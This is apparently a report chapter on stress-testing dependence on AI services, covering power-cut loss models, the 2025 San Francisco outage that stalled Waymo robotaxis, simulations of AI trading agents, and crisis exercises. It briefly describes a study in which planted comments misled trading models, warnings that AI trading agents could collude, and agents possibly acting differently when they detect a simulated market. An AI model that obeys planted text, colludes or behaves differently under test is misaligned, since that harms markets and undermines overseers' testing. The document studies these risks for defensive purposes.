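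An organisation cannot stockpile an AI service, but it can store some of the service's results. A grid operator that always has tomorrow's forecast by noon today can lose its forecasting model for several hours without much harm. The hospital group cannot sort next week's referrals in advance, so it needs spare capacity in the form of nurses who can stop other work to sort them.

### Checks against real power cuts

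More detailed models are not necessarily more accurate, and researchers have done little to check these models against real events. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage Macroeconomic Impacts* (Sprintson and Oughton, 2025) cites a 2023 review which found that nobody had compared simulations based on input-output models with measured losses from outages.

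Sprintson and Oughton applied three types of input-output model, including the inoperability model, to the power cuts that followed Hurricane Ian in 2022, the Texas winter storm of 2021 and Tropical Storm Isaias in 2020. They measured each power cut in three ways: households cut off, electricity not delivered and light lost in satellite images. Average estimates of the losses ranged from $2.93 billion to $4.18 billion, and changing only the measure of the power cut could alter an estimate by up to 50.5%.

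Their input data show how this can happen. Isaias cut off more than twice as many households as Ian (6.4 million against 2.7 million), but Ian left slightly more electricity undelivered (395 million kilowatt-hours against 351 million). Someone testing AI dependence could similarly count the organisations affected, the failed requests or the hours of disruption, and should run the calculation with each.

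These choices affected the total loss more than the pattern of links between industries. This suggests that testers can trust the model more to find important links than to estimate damage in dollars. This result does not fully answer Oosterhaven, because all three models leave out much of how people adapt and so could agree on the wrong ranking.

Testers can account for some timing without a full simulation by solving the equations separately for each day. Sprintson and Oughton describe an earlier study that did this for the 2003 blackout in North America, using direct losses of 26%, 20% and 7% on three successive days. The study estimated a total cost of up to $6.53 billion, of which $2.12 billion came directly from the loss of electricity.

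A time-step simulation of the 2011 earthquake in Japan accounted more fully for recovery and substitution. It used a survey to set how long factories stayed shut, and was run with and without the power cuts. The two runs differed by 2.7 trillion yen. This is a sensible way to separate the effect of the power cuts from the earthquake's other effects, but the figure comes from simulations and was not directly observed.

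For a first test of AI dependence, the equations are good enough to shortlist links between sectors. Testers can then simulate the few that look most dangerous, using real figures for fuel, staff and spare capacity.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation owned by the utility PG&E cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. The failure spread from electricity to automated vehicles, then to roads and emergency services.

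Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But when its software is uncertain, a car may send a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. The times below come from Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026) and the city's reply, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

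| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects some dark traffic lights; its cars cope well for several hours |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and cars wait longer for answers |
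| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out; a disabled Waymo stops it on the way and delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is roughly the number of stops, not cars. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve it in about 60 cases.

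The weak point was the pool of human operators that all the cars shared. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo said at a March 2026 hearing that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That may be enough when only a few cars need help at a time. Suppose 20 operators are on duty and each answers two requests a minute, for a total of 40. At 38 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 44, the queue grows by four every minute, so after an hour 240 cars are waiting and a new request takes six minutes to reach an operator. The equations in this section would have predicted that a 16% rise in requests makes the problem 16% worse, but here it turns a short delay into a blocked street.

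Other links made the situation worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog of requests. Some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing a street could mean moving them in the right order. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that this may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

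The 911 centre received 3,978 calls, about 40% more than on an average day, though most had nothing to do with driverless cars. Its dispatchers also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, which took more than two and a half hours in total. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The same event overloaded both Waymo's hotline and its remote operators, so the city lost its usual way of getting a car moved when it needed it most.

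It is unclear how much of the gridlock Waymo caused. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks the true number was much higher because staff were too busy to record them all. But it also says it cannot easily use its records to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Waymo says many things can cause a two-minute stop, including ordinary congestion. To estimate how much the stalled cars delayed traffic, a tester would need the time and place of every stop. The city has asked the regulator to make this information public.

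Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and can now tell its cars that an area has lost power so they ask for help less often. These changes address the link that failed in December, but would not necessarily help when something other than a power cut stops many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks and blocked it for hours, KQED reported.

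## Simulating AI agents that react to one another

The Waymos that blocked San Francisco's streets all ran the same software, and some got stuck because others were in the way. Testers can look for such jams in advance by putting many copies of the software into a simulated city and switching off the traffic lights. They can run similar simulations of trading, purchasing or any other setting where one AI agent's action changes the conditions the next one faces. The inoperability equations are poorly suited to this because their links are fixed.

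### How a simulation works

To simulate the 60 hospitals from the earlier example, whose purchasing agents read about a possible saline shortage, testers would first build the setting, say a warehouse with 9,000 bags and hospitals that each order 100 a week. They would add the agents, run a few ordinary weeks to check that nothing strange happens, and then release the news report. They would then repeat the run, changing one feature at a time.

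Suppose some hospitals use AI agents that triple their orders when they read the report, while the rest order by a fixed rule that ignores news. With 15 AI agents, orders total exactly 9,000 and the warehouse can fill them all. With 16, some hospitals receive less than they ordered and may order extra the next week to make up the shortfall. Testers would miss this threshold if they ran the simulation only with 10 AI agents.

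They can also vary the agents' underlying model, instructions, goal and amount of memory. Five models, four sets of instructions and six shares of AI agents give 120 combinations. Changing one feature at a time from a standard setting takes only 13 runs, but it can miss instructions that are dangerous only when most hospitals use them.

Testers then need to measure whether the agents act more alike than their circumstances justify. Some similarity is reasonable, since 60 sensible buyers might all order a little more after such a report. Testers also need to measure whether the agents' reactions to one another worsen the shock. They can do this by repeating the run with those reactions switched off, for example by hiding the warehouse's stock level from the agents, and comparing the two shortages.

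### Written rules and language models

Economists have long simulated markets using agents that follow written rules, such as "sell a tenth of the portfolio if prices fall 5% in a day". These agents need little computing power and give the same result every time, and a tester can trace a crash back to the rule that caused it. However, they can't react in ways that nobody thought to include in the rules.

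An agent run by a language model can read the news and respond in ways its designer did not expect, which is the behavior AI testers want to see. It is also harder to study because it may act differently in two identical runs, every decision costs money, and the model's provider may replace it before anyone can repeat the test.

A compromise is to record language models' decisions and feed them into a simpler simulated market. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) uses this approach to find how many agents it takes for similar decisions to cause a crash. Its weakness is that a crash may put agents in situations for which nobody has recorded a decision.

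### Do language models follow the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the people with four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. An asset was worth either 0 or 100, and each trader got a private hint that was right 70% of the time. Traders acted in turn and could see earlier trades. Ignoring the hint to copy the majority counted as herding.

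In one version, the price fully reflected what earlier trades had revealed, so copying was never profitable. In the other, the price moved more slowly and copying was sometimes profitable.

| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying never pays** | | |
| Followed the hint | 46% | 61% |
| Traded the same way whatever the hint | 19% | 9% |
| **Copying sometimes pays** | | |
| Followed the hint | 51% | 97% |
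| Traded the same way whatever the hint | 12% | 0% |

In most of the remaining decisions, traders stayed out of the market on one or both hints. In the models' 9%, they traded against the crowd, so even those decisions were not herding.

The models avoided herding partly through poor reasoning, since they often ignored what earlier trades had revealed. In one session the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales in a row. An agent considering a bad hint still chose to buy, on the grounds that a 30% chance of 100 made the asset worth 30. But the price already implied only a 15.52% chance of 100, and a bad hint should have lowered it further:

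$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1552}{0.3 \times 0.1552 + 0.7 \times 0.8448} \approx 0.07$$

The asset was worth about 7, so the agent should have sold.

The models did herd once the prompt told them when herding would be profitable. In the second version, they herded in 47% of all decisions, out of the 82% in which it was the best choice, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. Asking them to act as profit-maximising professional traders changed little. Hansen and Lee treat the explicit advice as a stand-in for the tuning that a financial firm would probably do, so the untuned models may herd less than the agents that firms eventually use.

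The experiment also gave each agent its own hint. If the agents of a hundred funds all read the same news report, they share a single hint. If that hint is right 70% of the time, they will all be wrong at once the other 30%. A model can therefore herd less than people do and still make a market more fragile.

### Bubbles depend on the instructions

Henning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, had language models trade in a classic laboratory market where people tend to produce bubbles, paying far more for an asset than it is worth until the price collapses. The models kept the price near the asset's true value, with only slight bubbles, and their strategies varied less than people's. The researchers warned against substituting language models for human traders in such experiments.

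In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) built simulated markets in which bubbles appeared. The markets resembled a real exchange, with a book of waiting orders and shares that paid dividends. Lopez-Lira told some agents to look for undervalued shares, others to follow price trends, and others to stand ready to buy and sell. The agents stuck to their assigned strategies.

The two studies differ in several ways, but assigned strategies are a likely reason for their different results. Agents told to chase a trend will push up a price that is already rising. A tester therefore needs to know an agent's instructions as well as its model. The record of AI use suggested earlier has no field for instructions and would need one for any agent that trades or buys.

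### One false story for everyone

The outcome of a more recent simulation depended on shared information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in one share whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders were language models and the rest traded at random. The price followed the true value more closely when there were more models.

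The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round, all stating that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and that agents should trade on a lower figure. When the value jumped to 120, an agent that believed the comments would have estimated it at about 90 and sold at 100 when it should have bought. In markets made up only of models, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in markets of random traders. The share of orders in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

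Because the comments told the agents what to do, the experiment partly measured obedience. People who trusted the same comments might have done just as badly, but the study had no human traders for comparison. Ross and colleagues also ran each setting only three times.

In a separate test, the researchers gave seven models 64 invented market situations. They compared the models' decisions after removing the part that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remaining parts were more alike among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than 21 pairwise comparisons would suggest, because all the pairs come from the same seven models. Some of the similarity may also reflect good judgement, since the situations included price trends and analysts' views that any competent trader might respond to.

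### Selling by automatic rule

Agents can also sell at the same time without sharing an opinion. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI advisers that manage many clients' savings. These advisers follow equations calibrated to measurements of real models and investors and to 33 years of US share returns.

The simulation confirms that millions of clients do not mean millions of opinions. If *N* clients' agents have views with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth this many independent investors:

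$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

At chatbot providers' current market shares, ρ is about 0.49, so even a million clients are equivalent to only 2.0 independent investors. Spreading the clients evenly over very many providers would raise this only to 3.5, because different companies' models also tend to give similar answers.

The market-wide selling in the simulation came from automatic risk controls, not from these shared opinions, which mostly moved money from one share to another. One rule reduces a client's investments when prices become more volatile. For a client who normally holds 60% in shares, the target volatility is 12%. If measured volatility doubles to 24%, the rule halves the client's holdings. All the agents measure volatility from the same prices, so many of them sell on the same day. Their sales make prices more volatile, which triggers more sales.

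Kohli compared these agents with a traditional automated adviser that has the same opinions but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. In the worst 1% of five-day periods, the AI agents pushed the market down 1.47 to 1.90 times as far as the traditional adviser did. When Kohli replayed the crash of 2020 with such agents managing 10% of the market, prices fell about 8.6 percentage points further.

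Three changes together cut the worst losses by 63%, at no measurable cost to clients: giving agents different thresholds for selling, spreading each agent's sales over several days, and limiting the agents' total trading. Dividing clients among more AI providers did not reduce the worst losses.

Some of this result comes from how Kohli built the agents. The agents' opinions can only adjust a portfolio slightly around a fixed long-term plan, so no agent can read the news and decide to sell everything, as a real language model might. Kohli also assumes that different companies' models share 48% of the variation in their views. That is almost exactly the figure that the results of Ross and colleagues imply, so the finding about providers isn't independent support for those results.

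Which remedies work depends on who else is in the market. Slowing trades made crashes worse in Meng and Chen's simulation, where the market relied on fast AI traders to be ready to buy. Kohli's agents manage savings, and other traders don't rely on them in this way. Before slowing down AI agents, regulators would need a simulation that contains both kinds of agent.

### A crisis in minutes

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann make the best-known argument that AI will speed up financial crises. They use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, and argue that AI worsens the financial system's existing weaknesses of heavy borrowing, shortages of cash and poor information about who owes what. According to a summary of their VoxEU column, *AI financial crises*, stress that might once have taken days or weeks to unfold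 could take minutes or hours.

In a simple example, two banks hold the same bonds, and each must decide whether to sell. The table gives the first bank's payoff in invented numbers.

| | Other bank holds | Other bank sells |
|---|---|---|
| First bank holds | 100 | 80 |
| First bank sells | 98 | 90 |

If *p* is the chance that the other bank sells, selling is the better choice when

$$98(1-p) + 90p > 100(1-p) + 80p$$

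which is true whenever *p* is above 1/6. Human managers might spend days gathering information and hoping that the other bank holds on. Two AI systems with similar data could estimate *p* almost at once, and if both put it above 1/6, both would sell immediately.

Speed can also calm a market. If both systems put *p* below 1/6, both hold and the scare ends sooner. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that AI could stabilise the system, depending on the severity of the shock and the AI's goals.

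Hansen and Lee's finding that models are reluctant to herd only partly answers this argument, in which selling early is profitable, because their models did copy others when told that doing so was profitable. A stronger reply is that many financial processes have built-in delays. US stock exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes after a 7% fall, and many investment funds pay out only once a day. But halting share trading doesn't stop bank withdrawals. In March 2023, customers without AI agents tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day.

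Firms may also give agents too little authority for this to happen soon. In June, Breeden (2026) noted in *Agents of change* that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to build their own AI systems, connect them directly to those of financial firms and prepare emergency lending that starts automatically. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) is more doubtful that officials can keep up. AI agents may learn to predict people who cannot predict them, which would put a central bank at a disadvantage. Brunnermeier proposes keeping some markets separate so that people can still run them, and making central banks' rules simpler and less ambiguous. Automatic lending would be predictable, but agents might learn to trade just before it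 is triggered. Testers could check for this in a simulation before authorities announce the rule.

The simulations described so far do not show how fast a crisis would unfold. The shortest time step in Kohli's simulation is a trading day, and the rounds in Ross and colleagues' market do not correspond to any length of time. A fair test would need to simulate how long each model takes to answer, how long each order takes to fill and when each payment is due.

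### When the first offer wins

Speed also determined which businesses made the sale in a simulation outside finance. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace, in which AI agents shop on behalf of customers and deal with agents that sell on behalf of businesses. One set of experiments had 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as restaurants and home-repair firms. Each customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, messaged their agents, compared offers and paid.

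The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers when search results were ideal, but did much worse as the market grew. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a good one.

This habit of accepting the first offer could make hospitals depend on the same supplier within a morning. If the agents of all 60 hospitals ordered saline this way, the fastest supplier could run out while slower ones still had plenty. A register of contracts from the day before would not have listed that supplier as critical.

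A closed simulation leaves out the later effects on patients. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify economies of AI agents partly by how easily their effects reach the human economy, and expect those effects to spread very easily unless someone designs the agent economy to limit them. Testers would therefore need to feed the unfilled saline orders into a model of the hospitals.

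### Project Logos and digital twins

On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched Project Logos with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulated market. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), some asset managers in the market will follow written rules and others will be run by language models. Researchers will compare how the two kinds choose investments under the same conditions, and study how the language models interpret information and respond to limits over time.

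The partners also want to find out what makes the agents' decisions similar, whether stress and uncertainty make them more similar, and what could change this. They plan to produce a working prototype and a report. BIS lists the project as ongoing and has published no results.

Breeden hopes the work will also help to test safeguards. One is adding public goals, such as stable markets, to agents' objectives. Another is a switch that limits or stops trading across the market if faulty models cause a collapse. Testers should check the switch for false alarms, because a halt can frighten investors into selling whatever they still can.

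Logos is about herding, but agents can also act alike because they have learned to cooperate at other traders' expense. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned in November 2026 that AI trading agents could collude. To find out why agents trade alike, testers could hide each agent's trades from the others. This should stop herding, since the agents would have nobody to copy, and also collusion that relies on watching and punishing rivals. If the trades stay similar, the cause is probably a shared model or shared news. If the similarity disappears, testers can use profits to tell herding from collusion, because collusion should raise the agents' joint profits above the competitive level.

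A more ambitious idea is a digital twin, a virtual copy of a real system that testers keep up to date with real data. The BIS has explored one for climate risk in Project Danu. Breeden suggests that AI could use a twin of the financial system to simulate how participants would affect one another. Such a twin would start from what firms own and owe in the week of the test, rather than from a market with one invented share, as Ross and colleagues' study did.

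Such a twin would need far more frequent data than the Bank of England collected for its first system-wide exercise. It would also need the firms' actual agents, or close copies with the same instructions. If the agents were wrong, the twin would describe how a crisis develops badly, even if accurate data on holdings let it describe the start well.

### What makes a simulation credible

Testers can check a simulation by seeing whether it reproduces a real event. Kohli's replay of 2020 does not provide this check, because AI advisers did not manage 10% of the market then and nobody can know what they would have done. October 1987 would be a better test of Kohli's rule-based agents. Investors had $60 billion to $90 billion of shares under formulas that called for selling as prices fell, so a tester could give the agents those formulas and see whether they produce selling on the scale that occurred.

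Such replays are harder with language models because their training data may include accounts of the event. An agent asked to trade through March 2020 may have been trained on reports that US shares recovered by August. Testers can change the names, dates and prices, but a capable model might still recognise the event. Testers should therefore also use events that happened after the model's training ended.

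The right comparison also depends on whom the agents represent. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether models trading US shares switch between investment styles for the reasons given in theories of human investor behaviour. The models only partly did so, which is a problem for anyone using them to stand in for human investors. A simulation of AI traders should instead be checked against records of real AI trading, which regulators would have to request from firms.

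Results should also hold when irrelevant details change. Hansen and Lee's traders originally received a white hint for good news and a blue one for bad. When the researchers made good news red and bad news green, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. A tester who had used only the older model might have concluded that AI traders in general had this weakness. Testers should repeat important results with several current models and with reworded instructions that keep the same meaning.

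Finally, testers should write down their predictions before seeing the outcome. Kohli partly did this by fitting a warning index to some simulated economies and checking it on others. The index explained 56% of the variation in the worst losses, while the concentration of AI providers explained none. But the same equations generated all the economies, so the check does not show that the index would work in a real market.

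A firm could test the simulator with little effort by predicting how its trading agents will respond to a Bank of England interest-rate decision. The evening before the decision, it could run the agents in the simulator three times, once each for a rise, a cut and no change. The next day, it could compare the orders the agents placed with the prediction for the outcome that occurred. This comparison could also reveal whether the agents trade differently when they can tell that a market is simulated. The Bank announces rates eight times a year, so the firm would have eight checks a year, though probably none from a crisis.

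## Rehearsing the response with people

A simulation can show that 60 purchasing agents would empty a saline warehouse, but not whether a manager would notice and stop the orders. That depends on who is on duty, what they have heard and whose permission they need. A scenario exercise tests this by giving those people the news piece by piece and letting them decide what to do.

### How to build an exercise

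Organisers should first choose the decisions they want to test. The invented hospital group, for example, might want to know who would take its referral tool out of service, how soon, and who would decide that it was safe to use again. A vaguer aim, such as testing "AI resilience", would not help organisers decide whom to invite.

The organisers then invite the people who would make those decisions in a real incident. The head of planning, who wrote the plan, is a poor substitute for a night manager who may never have read it.

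The players learn about the event through injects, which are timed pieces of news such as a doctor's phone call or an alert on a screen. For each inject, organisers record the time, the recipient, the channel and the decision it should force. They also need alternative injects in case the players' earlier decisions rule out the planned ones. For example, if the 10:30 inject depends on the referral tool running, it will make no sense to nurses who switched the tool off at 10:00.

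A control team sends the injects, plays everyone who is absent and works out the consequences of the players' actions. In a small exercise this may take two or three people. *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a much larger exercise that the agency held in April 2024. More than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations responded from their own workplaces to an invented attack on cloud services. A control team in Virginia ran the three-day event and kept simulated news and social media up to date.

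Observers record when each player learned each fact and when they acted on it. Players' memories are not reliable enough for this, because by the end everyone knows the cause and many will believe they suspected it early. The debrief should start the same day. Organisers then give each fix an owner, a deadline and a way to check it. "Improve contact with the vendor" is too vague to check, so the test could be whether the vendor's engineer answers a call within 15 minutes on a Sunday.

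### A discussion or a timed simulation

In a tabletop exercise, players talk through what they would do. A half-day exercise with twelve people takes six working days of staff time, plus preparation. Cyber Storm IX would have taken 6,600 working days if everyone had played for all three days.

A discussion is enough when the main question is who has authority, what a contract allows or whether two plans contradict each other, as in the withdrawn-access scenario. But delays are easy to miss in a discussion, because a manager can say "I'd ring the vendor" and the conversation moves on. In a timed simulation, the manager has to make the call and may spend most of an hour on hold, as one San Francisco dispatcher did with Waymo.

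A timed simulation is worth its cost when the outcome depends on queues, delays or which people have which information. Organisers should hold a discussion first, because it can reveal basic gaps, such as a missing phone number for the AI provider, before they pay 200 people to take part in a simulation.

Some exercises combine practising a response with discussing policy. GridEx, the North American electricity industry's exercise, ran for the eighth time in November 2025. Electricity companies adapt a shared scenario of cyber and physical attacks to their own networks and respond to it over two days, while executives and officials discuss policy questions separately.

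CMORG, a partnership of firms and authorities, now runs a similar series called SIMEX for the UK financial sector. The Bank of England's *Sector Simulation Exercise* (2019) describes the 2018 round, in which 29 major firms and market operators spent a day responding to a simulated cyber-attack in real time. Afterwards they explained in writing how they would cope with a long outage at one very large bank, which would unfold too slowly for a one-day simulation.

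### When the fault is in an AI service

AI providers need to take part, because customers often misjudge how much help a supplier could give. In Cyber Storm IX, many customers were surprised to learn how little of their data and workloads cloud companies could see during an incident. An AI provider might likewise be unable to tell a hospital which letters its model had misread. If the control team plays the provider, it will probably answer faster and more helpfully than the real one would.

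The provider should send at least two people. One joins the control team to make sure the symptoms are realistic, and the other plays the duty engineer and is not told the scenario in advance. Vendors who resell the model should come too, because some customers, like the grid operator in the earlier example, learn of faults only through them.

Organisers should not tell the players at first that AI is the cause. The time players take to suspect the model is one of the most useful results, and a title like "AI failure exercise" would make that measurement useless. An AI provider on the guest list could also reveal the cause, so organisers can invite telecoms and cloud companies too, or make every supplier available only by phone. If nobody suspects the model by a set time, the control team can send a strong hint so that the exercise still tests the later decisions.

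The exercise should also have two sectors need the same scarce backup, because members of a sector that rehearses alone can assume that a second provider would have room for them. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports a precedent for testing a shared dependency, in which 38 clearing houses around the world rehearsed the default of the same fictional member at the same time in November 2025. A clearing house normally tries to pass a failed member's trades to the surviving members, so a joint rehearsal can show whether many clearing houses are counting on the same few members.

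In the following injects, a bank and the hospital group both use Company A's model, and Company B is the backup for both. An overnight update has made the model confuse figures in long documents.

| Time | Recipient | Inject | Decision it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Bank | Forty customers report frozen accounts; ten is normal | Investigate or wait? |
| 09:10 | Hospital group | A pharmacist finds wrong doses in two discharge letters | Correct two letters or check them all? |
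| 09:30 | Bank | Security staff find an unfamiliar overnight login; it is a contractor's, but they learn this only if they ask | Declare a cyber-attack? |
| 10:00 | Company A | Two customers report odd results, but every automatic test passes | Warn all customers? |
| 10:30 | Bank and hospital group | If neither suspects the model, an online forum links similar errors to it | Switch it off? |
| 10:45 | Company B | The bank asks for 600 requests a minute and the hospitals for 300; Company B has 500 to spare | Who gets them? |
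| 11:00 | Everyone | The bank's contract turns out to guarantee it 400 | Can anyone overrule the contract? |
| 11:30 | Bank and hospital group | Company A announces a repair | When to switch back, and what to recheck? |

If Company B shared its capacity in proportion to demand, the bank would get 333 requests a minute and the hospitals 167. Under the contract, the hospitals would get only 100. If the hospitals came first, they would get all 300 they need and the bank would get a third of what it needs. The players may find that nobody in the exercise has the power to put the hospitals first. The organisers would then know to invite someone with that power next time.

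In a harder version, Company B can fail at 10:50 because it uses the same cloud company as Company A. There is some precedent in a Microsoft outage in November, which disrupted OpenAI as well as police departments, schools and governments, according to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

### What recent exercises rehearsed and found

Most large exercises have rehearsed attacks and outages, with AI at the edge of the story.

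| Exercise | Date | Players | Invented event |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's AI tabletops | June and September 2024 | AI companies, infrastructure operators and governments | Security incidents involving AI systems |
| SIMEX 24 | Autumn 2024 | UK financial firms and authorities | A failure that forces the whole sector to shut down and restart |
| Quantum Dawn VIII | 4–6 November 2025 | About 1,000 people, from over 100 financial institutions and other bodies | Hurricane, cut undersea cable, market outage and cyber-attack |
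| DyGIST | May 2026 | UK general insurers | Ransomware hidden in a software update |
| G7 exercise | 18 May 2026 | Finance ministries, central banks and supervisors | Cyber-attack on all seven countries |
| CMORG simulation | October 2026 | UK financial firms and authorities | Disruption of a global cloud provider |

The two CISA tabletops came closest to being about AI. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, they explored how companies and governments would share information about incidents involving AI. The agency drafted a playbook, then used the second exercise to test it with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. This is a good sequence for others to copy. But the exercises concerned security incidents, so a provider's own faulty update would have been outside their main purpose.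 AI agents have also become far more capable since 2024.

Quantum Dawn is the US securities industry's series of exercises, run by the trade body SIFMA. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* (2026) reports that the cut undersea cable was the hardest part. It concludes that a sector's dependence on a few telecoms and technology companies can matter more than anything else in such a crisis, and advises firms to learn more about the infrastructure their suppliers use and to practise disconnecting from a supplier and reconnecting. AI featured as a tool for attackers and defenders. The scenario would have tested dependence on AI if the cut cable had also separated European banks from models that run in the United States.

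In SIMEX18, an older UK exercise, firms differed widely in how readily they would suspend a service when they could no longer trust their systems' integrity. This may be the finding most relevant to silent degradation. The Bank of England warned that these differences could significantly affect markets and the wider economy. If three banks share a faulty fraud model and only one switches it off, that bank delays its customers' payments while the other two keep making bad decisions. Participants also found it hard to help a paralysed bank because banks store data in different ways.

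DyGIST, the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test, is partly a stress test and partly an exercise. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises insurers, ran it live over four weeks. *PRA DyGIST 2026 Response Center*, a diary by CyberCube, a company that sells risk models to insurers, covers the first two weeks in detail. On 5 May, insurers learned that, in the scenario, attackers had used AI-assisted deception to get into a software company and send its manufacturing customers a poisoned update. A week later, the disruption had spread to energy, telecoms, transport and other sectors. The PRA supplied assumptions for how long manufacturers would be offline but left some "to be confirmed", so insurers had to estimate losses from incomplete information.

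In the first week, some manufacturers without the ransomware shut down as a precaution, and CyberCube noted that it was unclear whether their policies would cover the loss. A hospital or bank deciding whether to switch off a suspect AI model could face the same uncertainty, and might wait too long as a result. CyberCube expects the PRA to publish results in December 2026.

The CMORG simulation of October 2026 used the kind of event most likely to take down several AI services at once. Its detailed lessons may take a while to appear, since the public report on SIMEX18 came more than ten months after that exercise. There was also a real outage on 20 October, when a power failure hit Google Cloud and disrupted UK banks (Digital Journal, *Power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupting UK banks*, 2026). Revolut customers had trouble withdrawing cash, making transfers and topping up cards.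 Firms could compare whom they called that day, and how quickly, with what they did in the simulation.

### Exercises on frontier AI

Business Quarter reported on 28 November 2026 that the UK authorities planned to hold an exercise on simultaneous AI incidents in December, but it gave no exact date. The exercise concerns coordination among the authorities, so it may reveal little about what banks or AI providers would do.

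The G7 countries have made less progress with their plans. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, announced on 16 October that they would hold tabletop exercises on AI, but officials had not set a date, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). These exercises also focus on attacks. According to Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026), they are meant to test how the financial system would withstand AI-driven cyber-attacks. The official statement, quoted in Borsa Italiana's *G7*, also refers to the effect of frontier models on cyber risk.

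Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, has called for broader preparation in a letter to G20 ministers and central bank governors. He asked firms and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption across many firms or "shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). The G7 could meet that request by adding a second case to its exercise, in which the same AI provider fails without being attacked.

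### Planning for the "day after"

Large US banks and AI companies are also planning separately for the aftermath of an AI catastrophe. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) reports that banks have worked on how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating after a large-scale attack, and that AI companies expect a political backlash. Mills found it unclear how far the federal government has planned for a crisis that combines the two.

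Providers' and banks' plans could conflict. After an attack, a provider might suspend a model to calm politicians while banks need it to clear a backlog. Neither would discover this by rehearsing alone. Banks also worry about customers who give AI agents their passwords, and one economist has raised the possibility that agents could cause a bank run by moving their users' cash to accounts with higher interest. An exercise could test whether a bank would block every agent at once and what it would tell the customers who rely on them.

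Exercise designers were using the phrase "day after" by 1995, when RAND, a US research organisation, ran a series called *The Day After… in Cyberspace*. Officials and industry executives faced attacks on American phone networks, transport and banks during a crisis in the Persian Gulf. They first dealt with the imagined future crisis, then returned to the present and decided how to prepare better. That last step is easy to add to any tabletop exercise. Once the bank and the hospital group have argued over Company B's capacity, they can spend an hour drafting the contract terms that would have settled the dispute.

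### How exercises go wrong

Organisers can script an exercise to ensure success. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military exercise, the commander of the opposing force sank 16 American warships in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what the opposing force could do, and the American side won. Restarting was defensible, since thousands of people still had training to complete, but the first result was more valuable and an honest report has to lead with it. The equivalent in an AI exercise is a control team that lets the backup model work at 11:00 to keep the exercise on schedule.

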